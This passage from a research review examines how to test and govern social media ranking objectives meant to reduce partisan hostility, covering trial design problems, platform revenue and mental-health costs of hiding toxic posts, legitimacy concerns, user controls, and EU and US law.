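A waiting period before the algorithms start helps because many people leave early. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the sample. Everyone's feed stayed unaltered for at least 14 days after sign-up, so the algorithms can't have caused those early departures. Later losses are a bigger problem because the algorithms could have caused them. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although 5,294 still had the extension. Many participants were confused about when they would be paid,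 and the team now recommends monthly messages with the date of the next survey and payment.

Non-compliance shrinks the measured effect. If only a share $c$ of people's scrolling passes through the altered feed, and the effect is proportional to exposure, the trial will measure an effect of $c \times d$ instead of $d$. It will need $1/c^2$ times as many people to detect it, or about 1.4 times as many when $c$ is 85%. Stray and colleagues accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. If everyone were at that minimum, the trial would need about 11 times as many people as one that also covered phones.

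Researchers should compare participants by the group they were assigned to, because people who use a feed as instructed differ from those who don't. Researchers can report the effect on compliers separately, but that estimate needs extra assumptions.

### Too little politics, elections and guesswork

An objective that acts only on political posts can't do much in a feed with few of them, such as the median American user's Facebook feed in 2020. Researchers can screen for people with more political feeds, as Piccardi and colleagues did, but the result applies only to them. Stray and colleagues' Diverse Approval arm instead added posts until at least 15% were about political or social issues. Most feeds already reached 15%. Where feeds fall short, the control group needs the same addition, or the trial will test the effect of extra political posts along with that of the new objective.

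An election during the trial affects both groups, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. But it can change the size of the effect, because feeds then carry more politics and campaigns also reach people elsewhere. An operator should save the control group's feeds throughout the trial, in case the ordinary ranking changes, and repeat the trial outside election season. All arms should start on the same day. In Stray and colleagues' trial, software delays spread the start dates over six weeks, so comparisons between arms mix the algorithm's effect with the effect of timing.

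Participants who guess the purpose may give the answers they think researchers want. This biases the comparison if people with altered feeds guess more often than the control group. It helps to describe the study neutrally and to give everyone the same extension and the same delay. A custom feed advertised as "less hateful politics" would give the purpose away. Researchers can also send a later survey that looks unrelated, as Walter did, and ask at the end what participants thought the study was about.

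### Effects that pass between users

A person with a calmer feed may write fewer insults, which also changes what friends in the control group see. Suppose a new objective lowers a user's hostility by 0.03 SD directly, and by another 0.03 SD if everyone else has it too. Giving it to everyone would then lower hostility by 0.06 SD. If a trial gives it to a random half of users, both groups receive half of the indirect benefit. The difference between them is only the direct 0.03 SD, so the trial misses half of the total effect.

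Assigning whole communities, such as towns or online groups, keeps more of these effects within each arm. It also requires more people, because members of a community resemble each other. With $m$ people per community and a correlation of $\rho$ between members' outcomes, the sample must grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 1,000 people per community and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 11. Each group therefore needs about 85,000 people in 85 communities, rather than the earlier 7,700 people.

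An operator can also vary the share of users who get the new feed, giving it to nobody in some communities, half of the users in others and everyone in the rest. In the half-treated communities, comparing users with and without the feed shows its direct effect. Comparing users without the feed in those communities to users in communities where nobody has it shows how the feed affects people indirectly, through other users.

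### Creators who adapt

Altering only the participants' feeds gives creators no reason to post differently. The general problem is that a creator's experience depends on which ranking viewers get, as Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) explain in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace*.

The alternative is to assign creators at random to the new objective or the old one, and rank each creator's posts by that objective for every viewer. But the new ranking may put one creator's post third while the old ranking puts another creator's post third, and only one can appear there. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) describes a design that computes separate rankings for the two groups, and *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes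 rules for merging such rankings. Nandy and colleagues' method lets the experimenter trade the quality of the merged list against the amount of computation, but they tested it in simulations.

These designs can measure a new objective's effect on creators' reach. To learn whether creators write differently, the operator would also have to tell them what the new ranking rewards and give them months to respond. Assigning communities to arms works for a local newspaper, whose audience is mostly in one place, but not for a national politician with followers in every arm.

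### Ranking models that learn from each other

A platform's model keeps learning during a trial, often from the reactions of both the treatment and control groups. If a bridging feed shows an article that supporters of both parties like, those likes can lead the ordinary model to show it to the control group. The two feeds then become more alike, and the trial may underestimate the new objective's effect.

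Brennan, Lin and colleagues found signs of this in a large test that assigned countries to different algorithms (*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, 2023). The new algorithm favored recent content. Engagement with that content was higher in control countries whose users had previously watched or read much the same things as users in treated countries.

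A platform can reduce the leak of data between the two models in three ways. Training each model only on its own group's data stops the leak but gives both models less to learn from, which hurts a smaller group's model more. The platform can limit this problem by making the two groups the same size and leaving all other users out of the comparison. Dividing the posts between the groups as well separates the models further, but each user then sees fewer posts. Assigning whole clusters of similar users to each group avoids discarding data, provided that the clusters capture who influences whose recommendations. According to *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), running the two groups in complete isolation is often infeasible.

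A platform could instead switch all users back and forth between two objectives. This works for outcomes that reset quickly, such as clicks, but opinions and newly followed accounts would carry over from one period to the next.

### Separating exposure from engagement

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulate a change across a whole network instead of running a trial. Their model predicts how often user $u$ will retweet account $l$ in a month:

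$$E[R_{ul}] = \nu_u \, q_{ul} \, p_{ul}$$

Here $\nu_u$ is the number of posts the user sees, $q_{ul}$ is the share of those posts that come from the account, and $p_{ul}$ is the chance that the user retweets a post from the account after seeing it. A user who sees 400 posts, 5% of them from one newspaper, and retweets a tenth of those will retweet the newspaper twice. A new ranking objective changes $q$, while a warning about misinformation changes $p$.

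The researchers fitted the model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In 54 of 55 months, it described users' behavior better than assuming they would repeat the previous month's behavior. The exception was March 2020, when Italy's COVID-19 lockdown began. They then simulated giving a chronological feed to different shares of users. When all users had it, the audiences of these politicians and outlets were less sharply divided into camps in every run, and retweets fell by 1.5 per user a month. When only 10% of users had it, the audiences were less divided in 86% of runs.

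The simulation shows how an effect on the whole network might grow with coverage, which individual trials can't measure. It doesn't solve the three problems above, because it holds politicians' posting fixed and doesn't model effects that spread between users or carry over from month to month. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they ignored the month before. The researchers had no record of what people saw, so they inferred it from retweets, whereas a platform could use its own viewing logs. Separate audiences aren't necessarily hostile to each other. The method is best for deciding which objectives to test in a real trial.

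### What to measure

An operator should choose these measures, and the formula for any index, before the trial begins.

| Measure | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Every post displayed, its position and how long it stayed on screen, in all groups | A null result could mean that the feed barely changed |
| Attitudes toward both parties | Separate ratings of each party's supporters | Cooling toward allies looks like warming toward opponents |
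| Policy views | Positions on several current issues | The feed shifts opinions while party feelings stay the same |
| Accuracy | Knowledge of recent news, and beliefs about opponents that polling can check | People become friendlier but less informed |
| Experience | Whether people found posts useful, upsetting or harmful | The feed helps society but makes users miserable |
| Use time | Minutes on each platform, including phones | A move from computer to phone looks like a loss of interest |
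| Follow-up | The same attitude questions after the old feed returns | Nobody knows whether the effect lasts |

The log should include each post's position because position strongly affects reactions. Greenwood and Garg found that users were four times as likely to like a post in first place as one that never rose above fifth. The logging should also be tested before the trial. A software fault spoiled Stray and colleagues' counts of Facebook posts viewed before September 2024, so they couldn't report the engagement rate they had planned.

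Measuring accuracy requires more questions than the five headlines per survey that Stray and colleagues used. The standard error of their estimate for news knowledge was nearly four times as large as the one for polarization.

They also took their final survey while the feeds were still altered, so it can't show how long the change in feelings would last. Surveys two weeks and two months after the old feed returns would help answer that. The operator should keep recording exposure during those months, because any accounts participants followed during the trial would still affect what they see.

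## Costs to users and platforms, and who sets the objective

A company that stops ranking mainly by engagement may lose users and advertising revenue, and a calmer feed can leave some users worse off. The new objective also affects how millions of people encounter politics, so it matters who chooses it.

### What a two-week test misses

Companies have tried many alternatives to ranking purely by engagement but have published few of the results. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) compiles available evidence from leaked documents, published studies and a workshop that included people from seven large platforms.

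There is strong evidence that engagement-based ranking keeps people using a platform. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. When Guess and colleagues moved people to chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But these figures measure the loss from giving up the whole ranking system, which also uses signals of quality, so they don't show what a platform would lose by giving engagement less weight.

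Adding quality signals can reduce use at first and increase it later. When YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was growing relative to a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality signals, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of ads, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

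Companies often decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, when YouTube's change would have looked like a failure. An operator should keep a random group on the old ranking for at least six months and compare how many people in each group still use the platform. But both examples come from leaks or insiders' accounts, and neither concerns partisan hostility. Not every new signal makes up for the engagement it loses, either. According to *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), Pinterest's past attempts to make its recommendations more diverse reduced clicks and saves by more than 1%.

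Surveys are another source of signals. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already asking users about individual posts, but the workshop may have attracted companies interested in the idea. A commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute describes surveys as far from pervasive in recommendations. Users' answers are hard to predict. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, which means they explained about 4% of the variation. Several platforms reported that predicted answers were associated with long-term use, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

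### What happened when toxic posts disappeared

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured the downsides of a stronger intervention. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, to install a browser extension. After two weeks of normal browsing, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a random half of them for six weeks. Using the Detoxify model, it hid any text that at least three in ten people were predicted to call toxic, about 7% of what the platforms served.

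| Change per user | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | −0.4 minutes (not significant) | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Ads served per day | −2.3 (−27%) | −0.5 (−6%) | Not measured |
| Toxicity of the user's own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | Not reported |

At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand ads, Facebook's loss came to about 1.5 cents per user per day. Across billions of users, that is a large loss unless advertisers would pay more to appear in a calmer feed.

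Much of the lost time seems to have gone to competitors. Participants spent about 2.3 fewer minutes a day in total on the three treated platforms, and 1.8 more on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. If only one company hides toxic posts, it may therefore lose users to rivals that don't. Each platform would probably lose fewer users under a rule that applied to all of them, because users would have fewer other places to find such posts.

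Participants themselves became less toxic, which would benefit their friends too. This change is direct evidence of the effects users have on each other, which ordinary trials miss.

Less use doesn't necessarily mean users were worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read further posts like the hateful one, while profanity made no clear difference. People can therefore engage with hostile content they would rather not have seen.

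A platform may be able to reduce hostility without users spending much less time on it. Stray and colleagues ranked toxic posts lower without hiding them, and total time on the three sites barely changed.

### Hiding toxicity can make people lonelier

A later experiment found that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health, though many people would expect it to help. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, followed 664 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer. Six weeks of hiding toxic posts raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD, the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points, and loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding a similar number of randomly chosen posts from other participants did not change their mental health, so missing posts in general can't explain the result.

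The researchers suspect that toxic posts are often part of people's social lives. A user can learn from a cousin's rude post what the family is arguing about, and hiding the post removes that connection. Consistent with this, the harm from hiding toxic posts was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers, as opposed to celebrities and organizations.

The sample was small, and a rough 95% interval for the effect on symptoms runs from 0.05 to 0.25 SD. Stray and colleagues found no significant change in well-being in a much larger trial, but they moved posts and did not use the same clinical questionnaires. The harm may be specific to hiding posts, though nobody has tested hiding and demotion side by side. For now, demotion looks like the safer choice, and any trial of a toxicity filter should measure loneliness. The researchers also suggest labeling toxic posts and letting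 users decide whether to open them, but people in Jia and colleagues' experiment saw content warnings as a threat to free expression.

### Why a platform might choose the wrong reward

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) uses an economic model to explain how a platform can promote extreme content without anyone intending it. Readers in the model use a ranked list of articles to learn about something uncertain, such as the benefits of a vaccine. They behave like the readers D'Ignazi and colleagues studied on their experimental news site. For example, those with extreme views like and share articles more often.

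As on that site, $\eta$ is the extra reward for a like or share. In the long run, the clicks that go to articles at position $y$ are roughly

$$C(y) \propto \left(1 + \eta\,\mu(y)\right) f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is how common such articles are and $\mu(y)$ is how readily people like or share them. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.3 for an extreme article and 0.1 for a moderate one, and both kinds are equally common. With no reward for likes and shares, they get the same number of clicks. With $\eta = 5$, the extreme article gets 2.5/1.5, or about 1.7 times as many.

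Total engagement rises too, because people with extreme views find more articles to share. A platform that cares only about engagement would therefore choose a very large $\eta$, while a public that cares only about accuracy and polarization would want it close to zero.

The researchers propose a tax on the platform for each like or share. If $E$ is total engagement, $H$ is the number of likes and shares, and $\tau$ is the tax on each one, the platform maximizes

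$$\Pi(\eta) = E(\eta) - \tau H(\eta)$$

A larger $\eta$ produces more likes and shares, and so a larger tax bill, which gives the platform a reason to reduce $\eta$. A regulator could collect the tax by counting reactions, without judging whether any post was true. But a flat tax would also penalize likes on wedding photos. Limiting the tax to political or health content would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide what counts as political. Facebook took a similar step voluntarily in 2021, when it stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares, according to documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

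The argument assumes that people with extreme views are more likely than moderates to like and share articles. If they weren't, a larger $\eta$ would reduce polarization and misinformation in the model. The model also assumes that the most accurate articles lie in the middle of the range, which is often untrue in politics. It defines polarization as a difference between what left-wing and right-wing users click on, so it has no direct implications for hostility.

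Germano and colleagues draw real-world evidence from Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which gave more weight to reactions and shares. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information became more extreme and more affectively polarized afterwards than people who did not. Unlike a trial on individual users, this comparison can detect effects of changing everyone's feed at once. But Facebook use was not randomly assigned. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, soon after the change, and the campaign may have affected people who followed politics online differently from those who didn't.

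### The objection from unaccountable power

Even an objective that left users and platforms no worse off would face objections to its legitimacy. A company that ranks posts to change how citizens feel about political parties is using its control over what they read for a political purpose. Voters didn't choose the company's managers and can't remove them. Most users wouldn't know about the objective. The tools that reduce hostility toward the other party could also serve a worse objective, such as reducing hostility toward the government. Researchers ask trial participants for consent, but a company that adopts their algorithm doesn't have to ask anyone. When a language model scores the posts, even the company may not know exactly what standard the model is applying.

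A company can also consult users to justify a decision it has already made. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try out survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers support a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Users who answered thought they were giving an opinion and had no way of knowing why Facebook had asked.

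One reply is that no ranking is politically neutral. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) showed 204 Americans randomly ordered lists of political articles with randomly assigned like counts. Position affected clicks about as much as in D'Ignazi's earlier experiment, and like counts affected them even more. Articles with the highest counts got 21% of the clicks, compared with 7.2% for those with the lowest. Some article has to come first in any list, so a company can't avoid influencing what people read. Germano and colleagues similarly conclude from their model that good intentions don't make an algorithm neutral.

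This reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. Deliberate influence is more dangerous than a side effect because a company that aims at a political effect will measure it and get better at producing it. The stronger conclusion is that both engagement and its alternatives need outside checks.

Publishing the objective is one such check. X's public code let outsiders see how much weight the ranking gave a reply, but weights alone don't show which posts people see or how they respond. An auditor would also need the classifier's version, a record of the posts each group of users saw, and the results of the company's own trials. Outsiders often struggle to get even public data. The European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*,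 2025). Publication also helps people game the ranking, so a company might reasonably show some details only to auditors.

### Whether civility protects the status quo

Political theorists in the agonistic tradition, such as Chantal Mouffe, argue that conflict is a permanent and valuable part of democracy. From this point of view, an objective that rewards civility favors people who are content with things as they are, because people who want change have to disturb someone to get attention.

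Suppose 100 posts demand rent control, 40 of them angry, and 100 defend the current law, 10 of them angry. A feed that hides angry posts leaves 60 posts for change and 90 against it, even though it treats every angry post alike. Ranking by diverse approval carries a similar risk when it hides a whole controversy.

The 2026 mental health experiment gives this objection some support. Most of the hidden political posts with a recognizable side came from the user's own side, so the filter hid allies' posts more than it shielded users from opponents' insults. This could make it harder to organize, but that remains a suspicion because the experiment did not measure political participation.

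The best answer uses Mouffe's own distinction between an adversary, whose ideas we fight, and an enemy, whom we want to destroy. An objective can discourage contempt for people while leaving room for angry demands, and the feed would still be full of conflict. Engagement-based ranking also doesn't reliably help people who want change, because it rewards whoever provokes the most reactions, including those who attack them.

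But this answer works only if the classifier can distinguish contempt from anger, and existing classifiers do so imperfectly and with biases against some groups. An operator should check by comparing how far posts for and against changing a policy spread before and after the objective changes. In the rent example, the share of visible posts that favor change falls from 50% to 40%, which would be a reason to redesign the objective even if hostility had also fallen.

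### Letting users choose

Letting users pick their own objectives avoids imposing one on them. Alexandria, a browser extension for X that researchers released in 2025, offers a library of 78 values drawn from the research literature, including well-being and productive discourse. The user selects some values, language models score each post against them, and the extension reranks the feed.

On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use controls to adjust their ranking, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users had opted out of its algorithmic feed in 2022. Prompts and better placement can increase use, and one platform increased participation as much as tenfold.

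In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tried to make choosing easier with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people for their preferences while they watch. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest avoiding such clips. It then steers YouTube's algorithm by imitating the viewing behavior of a person with those preferences, and it also adds and removes videos directly.

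In a ten-day study, people with Compass refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people with a version that waited for them to take the initiative. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49% of the Compass feeds and 20% of the others. The study had 15 participants and wasn't about politics, so it is only early evidence that timely questions work better than a settings page. It also doesn't show that people would keep answering for a year.

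Few people change their settings, so whoever sets the default makes the choice for most users. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. The other 65% changed the setting back, so people do use a control when they dislike the default enough.

Rarely used controls can still improve everyone's feed. Facebook found in 2022 that predicting which posts a user would dismiss and ranking those posts lower reduced viral inflammatory content by 8% to 10%. This also raised the share of posts that people said led to useful political discussions.

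Letting users choose the ranking objective does more to answer the objection that values are being imposed on them than to reduce polarization. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study mostly rejected insults aimed at their own side, so a feed that followed their wishes would still show them insults aimed at their opponents. One user's choice also affects others, because a user who enjoys attacks and shares them helps spread them to people who don't enjoy them.

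### Asking a sample of the public

A citizens' assembly could choose the default that most users will keep. A random sample of the public would study the evidence, question experts and decide how to trade one outcome against another. For example, members could decide how much less enjoyable a feed may become in return for a small fall in hostility, or whether anger at officials should count as hostility. Data can't settle these questions, and an assembly has a better claim than a product manager to answer them for the public. Americans have already taken part in deliberative polls on how chatbots should behave.

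The company that pays for an assembly could still write a slanted briefing or ignore the result. The assembly would be more credible if an independent body ran it and the company promised in advance to adopt the decision or explain publicly why it had not. A global platform would also need assemblies in many countries, and in some of them a majority might favor an objective that silenced a minority.

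Assemblies are too slow to set individual weights, which X changed several times in the last few months of 2026. They are better suited to choosing the outcome to aim for and the limits, such as a maximum loss of reach for any party's supporters. Engineers could then adjust the weights within those limits, and auditors could check the results. No large platform is known to have bound itself to an assembly's decision about its main feed.

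### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates the recommender systems that order posts, but it doesn't prescribe an objective. The strictest duties apply to very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | Duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main ranking parameters in the terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance | Online platforms, except small firms |
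| 27 | If there are several ranking options, let users switch easily from the place where the ranked posts appear | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender system that isn't based on profiling the user | Very large platforms |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year, including risks to civic discourse, elections and mental well-being, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce them | Very large platforms |
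| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | Very large platforms |

A platform can generally meet Article 38 by offering a chronological feed of followed accounts. It may keep engagement-based ranking as the default, and it doesn't have to publish its numerical weights. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, vetted researchers can apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, under rules in force since October 29, 2025.

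Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It first found that a platform had broken the Act on December 5, 2025, when it fined X €120 million, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. That case concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not how it ranked posts. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products.

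In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. The features at issue included a highly personalized recommender system (SCL, *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, 2026). TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

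On November 6, the European Commission issued the preliminary finding that comes closest to addressing a ranking objective. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends. The Commission is concerned about repeated exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image. A separate investigation into similar effects on Facebook and Instagram is continuing, according to Slaughter and May.

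These findings about recommender systems are preliminary, the companies can contest them, and they concern addiction and mental health, not political hostility. The duty to reduce risks to civic discourse could cover polarization, but a regulator would have to show that a feed causes it, and the measured effects are small. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) asks in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* what to expect on more contested harms if regulators can't enforce the Act against sexualized images of children. For now, the law does more to give Europeans information and an alternative feed than to change the default feed's objective.

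### Why an American law would be harder to pass

The US Constitution limits what a legislature could require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate and arrange posts. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that choosing and ordering other people's posts in a feed like Facebook's is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that a state may not interfere with it to impose its own idea of ideological balance. A law that required platforms to rank for approval across parties would probably be struck down, while a company that chose that objective itself would have a strong claim to First Amendment protection.

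The majority left open whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behavior, without applying any standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human being has made the expressive choice that the Constitution protects when a company uses an AI model to remove "hateful" posts and leaves it to the model to determine which posts qualify.
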